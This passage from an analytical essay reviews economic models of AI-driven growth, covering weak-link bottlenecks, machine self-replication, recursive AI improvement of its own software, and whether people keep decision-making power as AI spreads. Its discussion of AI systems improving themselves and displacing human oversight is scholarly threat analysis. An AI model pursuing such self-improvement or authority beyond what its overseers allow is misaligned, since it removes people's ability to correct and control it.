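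The table gives the minimum gap between machines and workers in each sector, in percentage points a year.

| Sector | January version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Agriculture | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Computers | 14.1 | 9.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Retail | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| Software | 7.3 | 3.8 |

In January, Jones and Tonetti concluded that machine productivity had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general productivity combined. The sector figures compare machines with labour alone, and in the March version they described the result that way and gave a minimum of three points. The figures fell mainly because they lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3.

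Even three points is a large difference over a working lifetime, but the estimate is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement" and warned in January that it was the weakest part of their results. If the automation rate they got from ChatGPT was twice the true rate, the March gap for private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the gap for software becomes negative. The result also depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour costs are highest.

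The paper also doesn't measure every kind of human improvement. The government's productivity figures already exclude the gains from longer schooling, so the gap is between machines and workers of a given education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than a graduate of 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. They think probably not much, apart from some benefit from better nutrition. When they simulate the future, they assume that workers improve by 0.5% a year.

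Their other historical calculation bears more directly on Flint's argument. They imagined that from 1950 machines kept improving at their actual pace but took over no new tasks. In the March version, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The January figure was 134%, which means productivity would have fallen. Better machines would have helped less and less because the tasks left to people would have limited growth.

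This explains how civilisation could grow so powerful while human brains stayed much the same. People did not have to improve much themselves, because they kept handing their work to faster parts of the system. This also supports a modest form of premise 3, because leaving tasks to people would have been far less of a disadvantage if workers had improved as fast as machines.

### While some human tasks remain

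The same model shows how much human tasks could limit the growth that Flint predicts in premise 6. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. If the tasks it performs became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by only about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and they assume this work accounts for a third of the economy. Output would then rise by 50% in the January version and by less than 20% in the March version.

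Some evidence suggests that the economy works like this. A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0% recently. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it, even though they use far more of it.

If people always had to do 5% of tasks, making machines infinitely productive at the other 95% would multiply output by 20 if σ were 0.5, and by less than four if σ were 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may go on doing for decades are comforting an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

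Their January forecast was accordingly cautious. Automation would speed up growth for at least 75 years, but output would be only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In March they added a scenario in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, compared with about 2% now. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He notes that people must still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can invert one almost instantly.

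*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Dominic Coey, 2026) traces this divide largely to the economists' belief in weak links. One of the optimists, the blogger Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, after which the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy supply. He argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

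That claim is too strong, because a shortage of electricity can hold back an economy just as a shortage of electricians can. But the kind of weak link matters, because engineers can redesign a power station, test it and build more, so it need not remain the slowest part for long. Flint makes this point about systems with no human components, and in Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth can eventually become explosive if machines take over every task. The dispute is mainly about when machines will do so, which depends on robots.

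People could also keep working without slowing anything down. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues in *We Won't Be Missed* that much of today's work may never be automated because future growth does not need it (as described in Fortune, 2026). Jones and Tonetti's model excludes this case by making every task essential. If an automated court employed someone to show visitors round the building, that person's speed would not affect how many cases it heard, whereas a judge who had to read and approve every ruling would limit the whole court.

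Premise 6 therefore needs a condition. While people still do an essential task and improve slowly at it, better machines can raise a system's output only up to a limit. That limit may be high. In the job where people take only 1% of the time, machines can make the whole job 24 times faster in ten years. Growth rapid enough to worry Flint could begin well before the last human task disappears, but it could not continue indefinitely until then.

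However, the ceiling applies to output, while Flint's definition of power covers any large effect on the future. Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward some of its risks, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. He gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, which could happen before robots can rewire a house.

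## How growth compounds when every part can be copied and improved

In premise 6, Flint predicts that people will improve every level of a system that has no human components, so its power will grow over years or decades. How much it grows depends on whether the improvements add or compound. A system that gains 10% of its starting level every year is four times as good after 30 years (1 + 30 × 0.1), while one that gains 10% of its current level every year is about 17 times as good (1.1³⁰).

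Growth is faster still when the percentage rises. Suppose a system improves by 10% in the first year and that rate then rises by a tenth each year, to 11%, 12.1% and so on. After 30 years the system is almost 180,000 times as good. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* does not specify which of these patterns to expect, although they lead to very different futures.

### Aeroplanes and cookware

Flint's evidence for premise 6 is the list of things people have already improved bit by bit, which begins with aeroplanes. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% every time the total number built doubled. Researchers later found similar patterns in many other products, and they call the relationship Wright's law, or an experience curve:

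cost of the nth aeroplane = cost of the first × n^(−b)

For a 20% fall per doubling, b is about 0.32.

The law ties cost to the number of aeroplanes built, so the pace of improvement depends on the pace of production. A factory that builds 100 aeroplanes every year doubles its total quickly at first, but the next doublings take two years, then four, then eight. Between the end of its first year and the end of its tenth, its costs fall by about half. If the factory instead doubles its production every year, costs fall by almost 90% over the same period, because improvement compounds along with production. Lower costs also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

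Aeroplanes as a whole have improved slowly since jets arrived. Most airliners cruise no faster than they did in the 1960s. Anastasia Kharina and Daniel Rutherford (2015) found that new airliners burned about 45% less fuel in 2014 than in 1968, a gain of 1.3% a year. Cookware has probably changed less, since a good frying pan from 1970 still does nearly everything a new one does. Mobile phones improved much faster, mainly because of the chips inside them.

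Flint's examples show that people keep improving things, but most of them do not show rapid compounding. A better reason to expect rapid compounding is that some systems can contribute to their own growth. Unlike aeroplanes, robots could reproduce by building more robots, and AI could improve itself by doing research on AI.

### Machines that build machines

In today's economy, reproduction soon runs into a shortage of workers. A firm can buy a second lathe, but it gains little unless it also has a second person to operate it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what economic models predict if machines could do the workers' jobs too. In the simplest case, output is

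Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B measure how productive each is. If machines can do everything, A is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if nobody ever improves the machines, their number grows exponentially. If people improve them as well, A rises and growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

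To estimate A for a real economy, we have to include everything the machines need. Suppose there are 100 identical machines, and each can make either one new machine a year or the steel for one. Growth is fastest when half make steel and half make machines, which gives 50 new machines a year. If ten old ones wear out in that time, the stock grows by 40%. If 60 of the machines made toys instead, the other 40 would build only 20 new machines, and the stock would grow by 10%. The fastest growth possible with given methods is called the *von Neumann growth rate*, after the mathematician John von Neumann. An economy reaches it only if it has the right mix of industries and reinvests everything it makes.

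Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated this rate for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors and list what each buys from the others. He used other statistics for the buildings and equipment in each sector and how quickly they wear out. He assumed that robots and AIs replaced every worker but that production methods otherwise stayed the same.

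Binder first assumed free labour, then added costs and delays one at a time. He assumed a robot body costs $30,000, about as much as a car, although humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands. At that price, a robot that worked almost continuously and produced as much value as a $30-an-hour employee would pay for itself in about six weeks. For computing, he used an estimate that matching a human brain takes around 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the true figure could be a hundred or so times higher or lower. He doubled the equipment needed for mining to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. He also added average delays of one month before new equipment becomes useful and six months for buildings.

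The table shows how long the economy would take to double if factories ran as they do now, and if they ran around the clock, as in a wartime emergency. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Doubling time at current use | Doubling time at wartime use |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Depletion and new energy sources | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
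| Delays in building | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of replacing workers matters little. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumed, the economy in the second row would double in 1.5 years at wartime use. A separate, similarly titled essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively estimates a doubling time of around a year for robots built with current technology and abundant AI labour, compared with six years for the last doubling of the world's robots.

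### Getting to the fastest mix

No existing economy could grow this fast straight away, because none has the right mix of industries. In Binder's calculation, machinery makes up 17% of the fastest-growing economy, compared with 1% of the American economy today, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5%. The United States would have to build a much larger machinery industry before it could build everything else quickly, and Binder finds that this takes several years.

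He uses energy production to measure the transition, because everything else needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. The output of machinery and metals could double within months. Energy production would take longer, even with living standards held at today's level. If the economy reinvested half its output and new plant took six months to become useful, energy production would first double in 4.3 years, then double again in 2.3.

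Because growth compounds, the size of the investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into a fully automated industry every year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation with older American statistics and found that the von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947. Because workers were expensive, factories replaced them with machinery. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the amount of machinery behind each dollar of output, so the economy could copy itself less quickly. If labour became almost free, engineers would have reason to improve other things, and some older methods might become worth using again.

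### Demand, resources and the last human jobs

Output could keep doubling every year only if somebody wanted it, and a family that has just bought a car does not want two the next year and four the year after. In Binder's fastest case, almost all the output is machines for making more machines, so consumer demand hardly matters, but the owners still need a reason to keep reinvesting. Binder argues that competition gives them one. If two equal countries could both grow at his wartime rate, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. Governments that fear their rivals might therefore push for growth that consumers have not asked for. This gives some countries a motive, but it does not show that most of them would act on it. Voters might prefer to spend the money, or object to having factories built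 across the countryside.

Raw materials could also run short. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that producing 30 times as much output would take more of the resources we currently use than the world has. Binder agrees about oil, estimating that building enough machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. But he finds that growth would continue on other energy sources, with a doubling time of roughly a year and a half on either nuclear power or solar panels with batteries, not counting construction delays. Metals matter less in his figures because mining uses only a small part of an industrial economy's equipment.

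Trammell and Korinek show how a fixed resource would limit growth. Suppose that land and other natural resources account for 5% of the value of production and nobody can make more of them. Machines alone can then no longer sustain growth, and technology has to keep improving. But each improvement goes much further than it does now. If α is the share of output that comes from inputs people can accumulate, then

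growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − α)

Today α, the share of inputs that can be accumulated, is about a third, because it includes machines but not workers. Technology that improves by 1% a year then produces growth of 1.5%. With full automation, α would be 95%, and the same 1% improvement would produce growth of 20%. On these assumptions, scarce resources would prevent growth from accelerating forever, but it could still be many times faster than today.

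Binder's assumption that machines do every job is harder to defend. The calculations about closure showed that an industry with 99% of its work automated still needs more people every time it grows. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that growth accelerates in basic economic models if AI fully automates labour, but notes that other bottlenecks could prevent this. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. He accepts that they may be right, but regards that prediction as a claim about technology rather than economics.

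A few specialised industries could also slow growth in ways that averages hide. When readers suggested that chip production would limit growth, Binder replied, under the username djbinder, that chips are too small a part of the total equipment. But he admitted that he had not studied chip production in detail, and that one of his larger sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck. He also assumes that somebody has already done the research needed to create the robots and AIs.

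Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because a doubling time of 1.2 years is the speed that present methods would allow if people removed every human bottleneck and reinvested nearly everything. New inventions could make growth faster, while politics, a few jobs that are hard to automate or a preference for spending could make it much slower.

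### Why research is different

Once machines can build machines, ten factories can do ten times the work of one. Research is less dependable, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation for it:

growth rate of technology ∝ L^λ / A^β

L is now the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The number λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for others. The number β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances.

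The ratio λ/β determines how much a growing research workforce achieves. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated it at about one-third for the economy as a whole, so the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%. Suppose AI took over all research while people still produced the goods and services. A richer economy could pay for more computers, which would do more research and make the economy richer again. Trammell and Korinek find that this loop sustains itself only if λ/β is at least 1. At one-third, the long-run growth rate would rise only from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half of it.

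The same automation could still cause a rapid, temporary surge in growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The surge could also lead to earlier development of the robots needed to automate production, in which case the faster growth would last.

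Some economists think other factors limit research. If experiments have to happen one after another, a million extra researchers may not help much. Profit could be another limit, because a company that invents a better process earns money from it only until someone invents an even better one. If AI led to new inventions every week, few companies would find it worthwhile to pay for one. Useful knowledge may also come from practical experience, which accumulates only as fast as the economy produces things.

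These limits probably vary in strength between fields. For semiconductors, Trammell and Korinek derive a ratio of about 5 from Bloom and colleagues' figures, fifteen times the average for the economy. Because the ratio is high for chips and software, the loop might sustain itself if AI automated research in those fields, even though it would fail for research in general.

### The mathematics of faster and faster research

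Growth depends least on new factories when AI improves its own software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AIs did all the research on AI software while the number of computers stayed the same. They count software as having doubled when the improvement is as useful for research as being able to run twice as many copies of the old AI.

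Their answer depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. It plays the same role as λ/β. Let S be the quality of software and E all the research work that anyone has ever done on it. Then

S ∝ E^r

To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With r = 1, they have to do as much new work as everyone before them combined.

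If a fixed number of people do the work, each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as long. AIs would work faster as their software improved. After each doubling they could do twice as much research per day, so we divide by two:

time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2 and AIs do the research, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. With the same r and a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would take 78% more time than the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% more time than the last even when AIs do the research.

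The next table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) would take if the first took one month and r stayed constant.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 times as long as the last | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | the same time | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 months |

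Progress could be fast for a while even when r is below 1. With r at 0.7, software would become about 30 times better within the first ten months, and the slowdown would become obvious only after that. Eth and Davidson think this gain is roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading AI systems when they were writing, though it would come from software alone.

When r is above 1, the equation predicts an infinite number of doublings in a finite time, about nine months if r is 1.2. That cannot happen. A given set of computers can do only so much, so r must eventually fall. Eth and Davidson think efficiency may improve a lot before then. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 30, a hundredth of what companies were using to train the largest models in early 2025. This suggests that training could become at least a hundred times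 more efficient.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how quickly software has improved with how quickly research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, and used the number of people publishing in the field as a measure of research effort. It found an r of 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data AIs need when learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

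Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate to about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements that engineers make after training. They cut it to 0.5–2 to allow for the fixed number of computers. In the past, researchers had more computing power for experiments each year, so some of the progress credited to their work may have come from the extra computers.

Both adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range covers every row of the table above, so a thousandfold improvement could take anywhere from three months to 85 years. Some of the evidence is also weak. The number of authors on published papers is a poor measure of effort at companies that publish little. Epoch AI's image figures measure the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power each one needs after training.

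Training time could also slow this growth. Leading models take months to train, so a good idea may not improve the AIs doing the research until the next model is ready. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as each training run were shorter than the one before. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But shortening the runs would use up some of the efficiency gains the AIs had found.

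Existing estimates of r, the return to research, come mostly from periods when staff, computers and software all grew together. In an explosion, the number of researchers would multiply while the number of computers stayed fixed, which nobody has observed. More data from ordinary periods may therefore not show what r would be in an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring r away from steady growth as future work.

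### Effects that start slowly

Reproduction and improvement would probably happen together, and each would help the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research. Better chips allow more AI research, better AI helps to design chips, and both raise output, which pays for more of everything. Together, these loops can overcome diminishing returns even if none is strong enough to sustain itself alone.

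A simplified example shows why growth could speed up so abruptly. If an extra unit of output eventually leads to another half unit, that half leads to a quarter, and so on, the total is two units. If each unit leads to 0.9 of another, the total is ten. If each unit leads to one more, the total grows without limit. Improving the ratio from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore doubles the total from five to ten, while improving it from 0.1 to 0.2 only raises the total from about 1.1 to 1.25.

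Davidson and colleagues quantify this effect in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their summary for general readers. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate and 13% would be enough to make growth explosive. Automating a task in computer hardware research would have about ten times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, because hardware research has had such high returns.

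The 13% figure is probably too low. The model behind it lets AIs make up for slow human work by doing more of something else, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model every task is essential. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, and show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also point out that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to show a dramatic change. In another of their simulations, which leaves out the bottlenecks, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years.

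If they are broadly right, slow growth today is weak evidence about what happens later. The loops could strengthen for years with little effect on national statistics before a small amount of further automation could have a large effect.

### Progress in AI up to late 2026

AI software has improved at a compound rate for years. Davidson and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which is a threefold gain in efficiency each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that pace, efficiency doubles in less than five months.

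Better algorithms probably account for most of the progress in AI. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80%, with the rest coming from more computing power and data for training. But researchers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which supports Eth and Davidson's decision to lower r when the number of computers is fixed.

These gains do not show how much AI contributed to its own improvement. Companies were also hiring more researchers and buying more chips, so efficiency could have compounded for the same reason that aeroplane costs fall when production keeps doubling. Acceleration is also hard to see in test results. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose by a steady 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for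 models without that kind of training. Points on such an index have no natural size, so a steady rise could reflect either linear or compounding growth in ability.

Estimates of AI's contribution vary. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up at 1.6 times in engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall AI progress. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the work of improving algorithms, and faster engineering does not by itself give companies more computing power. Lifland and colleagues inferred a larger speed-up of about 1.7 times at Anthropic from METR's investigation.

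Writing code and running experiments may be easier to automate than finding new ideas. As of early 2026, available tests mainly measured software engineering rather than the ability to think of research ideas and decide which to pursue. The feedback loop that Eth and Davidson describe needs AIs that can do all the research, so a high score on these tests does not show that the loop is close.

In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) expected an AI to train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though not in 2026. He thought this would probably happen first with a small model, because leading models cost much more and depend on the hard work of many people.

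### Is "years or decades" right?

Flint bases this timescale on how fast people usually improve things. That is a reasonable guess for a system that human engineers improve in the usual way, but aeroplanes show that such improvement can take half a century to halve a single cost. The models of reproduction give better support for a timescale of years. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested half its output would be about eight times its present size nine years after full automation, if the third doubling took as long as the second. More consumption or slower building would stretch this into decades.

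A timeline should also include the years before full automation. While people still do essential tasks, growth may speed up only slightly, as Jones and Tonetti forecast, and this period could last longer than the rapid growth that follows it. People who agree about the course of events might therefore say the change takes "decades" or "years", depending on whether they count from 2026 or from when the last bottleneck disappears.

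Software is the main reason to think Flint's range could be too slow. An AI company can copy a better program to all its computers in hours, while a better factory takes months to build. If AIs take over all the research and r is well above 1, much of the improvement could happen in less than a year. The 2026 evidence does not show that this has begun, but the estimates of r are too uncertain to rule it out.

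## When a more capable system gains power, and who holds it

All this growth would make systems better and more numerous. In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint concludes from improvement, without further argument, that the systems' power will grow too. This inference fails in some ordinary cases. If engineers redesign a chemical plant so that one faulty valve can no longer cause an explosion, they have improved the plant, but small changes to its design now matter less, which makes it less powerful by Flint's definition.

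Some abilities also have a ceiling. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that no machine can do better than the best people at noughts and crosses. AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. Grace guesses that most important tasks leave plenty of room to do better than people, but considers this an open question.

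Even where there is room, a capable system needs something to act on. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from his society, and how much he can draw on it depends on his job, his money, his rights and whether anyone listens to him. By the same reasoning, an AI's power would depend partly on what people allow it to do. Grace adds that AIs may well be better than people at absorbing what a society knows and at coordinating with one another.

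A better system usually becomes more powerful only if somebody gives it money, machinery or decisions to make. Flint's argument relies on premise 5 for this.

### Technologies that people held back

Flint bases premise 5 on people's habit of deploying whatever brings them power. He concedes there have been exceptions but names none. Biological weapons and human cloning are two common examples of restraint.

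President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. But the treaty has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The states that did comply gave up fairly little, because germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the superpowers already had nuclear weapons.

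People have refrained more consistently from human cloning. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and scientists in China announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Many countries ban human cloning, but few people want it anyway, and most cloned embryos die. A government that cloned its best general would also have to wait decades to learn whether the clone was a good general.

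Neither case seriously challenges premise 5, because neither technology offered a large and dependable gain in power. Nuclear energy is a better test because it was clearly useful. Fear of accidents still turned voters against it in several countries, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China kept building new ones. People can evidently refuse a valuable technology, but one country's refusal doesn't stop others from using it, and premise 5 requires only that somebody deploy a powerful system.

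### Limits on AI in late 2026

Flint's other evidence was that companies were rolling out machine learning as fast as supply and demand allowed. Governments and companies have since introduced some limits. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and requires the developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law limits how capable a model may be.

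Companies also restrict some releases themselves. Anthropic offers the public a version of its strongest released model with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and organisations working in those fields have to apply for the version without those safeguards.

So AI no longer spreads at exactly the pace the market alone would set. The difference seems small and comes from separate rules and company decisions rather than any agreed view of the safest speed.

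A company can also deploy a model without releasing it to the public, by using it to write the company's code and help design the next model. The model then serves the goals of the people who built it, as premise 5 predicts, and nobody else benefits from it directly.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made the best-known case that better AI will not quickly bring power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defines power as the ability to change one's environment, and argues that people should study AI's effect on power instead of comparing its intelligence with ours. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their central claim that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its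 power lie outside the AI, so improving its design cannot remove them.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) divides the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and organisations change around them. The last stage takes decades. When factory owners replaced steam engines with electric power, they gained little at first. The large gains came after they rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks this stage has hardly begun for AI, even in software engineering.

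One obstacle is reliability. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same ones, an office can safely give it those, but if it fails unpredictably at any task, the office has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Other obstacles have nothing to do with the AI. Even if a computer designs a drug quickly, a clinical trial can need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

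Much of this is compatible with Flint's argument. Narayanan also expects AI to increase human abilities enormously over a few decades, and hopes that people working with AI will become "the superintelligences of the future". Flint would count that as the kind of gain in power that worries him. They disagree about whether people will remain part of the systems. Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. A system with such operators still has human building-blocks, so on Narayanan's account, people might keep premise 4 false by choice.

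### Whether people can keep the decisions

Narayanan wants people to make that choice. He thinks a future in which AIs own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian, even if the AIs behaved exactly as intended, and that preventing it will take laws and politics. The *Guide* therefore describes the normal technology thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction.

Competition makes this choice difficult for any one firm. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra described managers who are "CEOs on paper" but have to let AI make every decision because all their rivals do. Narayanan agreed that companies were heading that way, but he expected the change to take decades and was not sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, which no company can now do without. He and Kapoor also concede in their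 essay that if a person has to approve everything an AI does, the approval tends to become a formality, or else a less safe competitor wins.

People can therefore keep important decisions only if most competitors have to follow the same rule. Some professions already work like this. For example, a hospital can't undercut its rivals by letting unlicensed staff perform surgery. But the rule has to cover every serious competitor, and for AI some of those are in other countries.

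### Adoption in 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their recent use of AI, and reported use has risen steadily. The share that said they had used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share answering yes to the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If that share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 50% in late 2029.

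Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the October release, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

Other measures give higher numbers because they measure different things. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

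However, a firm counts as a user whether AI drafts one email or sets all its prices. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Tabarrok notes that in a Census supplement covering last winter, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed. The rest were split almost evenly between those that said it had increased their headcount and those that said it had reduced it.

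So far, the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI use spreads faster than its effects. That may change soon, since the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, though both changes are still modest.

### Automation inside the AI industry

Cotra replies that averages across all businesses are a poor guide to the AI industry. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that once AI can do the work, regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay its use within the industry by a couple of years at most. Unlike medicine, the industry does not face heavy regulation or sell mainly to wary consumers, and its staff like new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier is slow to automate, they can try to do its work themselves.

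In the 2025 conversation, Cotra also distinguished the date when AI takes over the last job from the date when it first has explosive consequences somewhere. The most cautious hospitals and law firms determine when the last job goes, but they have no influence over when the first explosive consequences occur, especially if somebody uses AI illegally, ignoring the rules that slow everyone else down.

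Narayanan answered that whatever happened inside AI companies would affect the rest of the world gradually. But when Cotra asked him to imagine AIs inside these companies rising to lead teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money, he said this would substantially change his views. METR's finding that AI was the main reason for Anthropic's continuing fast progress is related evidence, although it concerns the speed of research, not authority over staff or money.

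The *Guide* acknowledges that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. By 2026 Narayanan thought AI might soon begin to improve its own speed, efficiency and other qualities that a computer can check, but not its creativity.

Census figures can't settle this dispute. AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers are a tiny fraction of American businesses, so they could automate almost completely without noticeably changing the national average.

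### When everyone improves at once

Power is partly relative. If both sides in a lawsuit hire AI lawyers that are twice as good, neither has a better chance of winning than before. Grace gives the example of "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally incredible virtual defence attorneys. Narayanan told Cotra that he didn't know what it would mean for AI to be good at running a company, because success means having an edge over other companies, which could use a copy of the same AI.

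Equal improvement can still affect the future. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built ever larger nuclear arsenals. Neither could safely defeat the other, but a small fault in either side's warning system could have killed hundreds of millions of people. In Flint's sense, both arsenals became far more powerful while the balance between them changed much less. This kind of growth is enough to support his conclusion about danger, but a conclusion about which systems will dominate others also depends on some growing faster than others.

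### How a small sector catches up

Suppose that machines run one sector of the economy without people, and that it produces 1% of total output. Let M be the output of this sector and R the output of everything else, growing at continuous rates m and n. Then

M/R = (1/99) × e^((m − n)t)

because the sector starts with one unit of output for every 99 elsewhere. It reaches half of the total when M = R, so

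t = ln 99 / (m − n) ≈ 4.6 / (m − n)

If the machine-run sector grows five percentage points a year faster than the rest, this takes 4.6/0.05, or about 92 years. If it grows 50 points faster, it takes about nine years.

| Years from the start | Share if 5 points faster | Share if 50 points faster |
|---|---|---|
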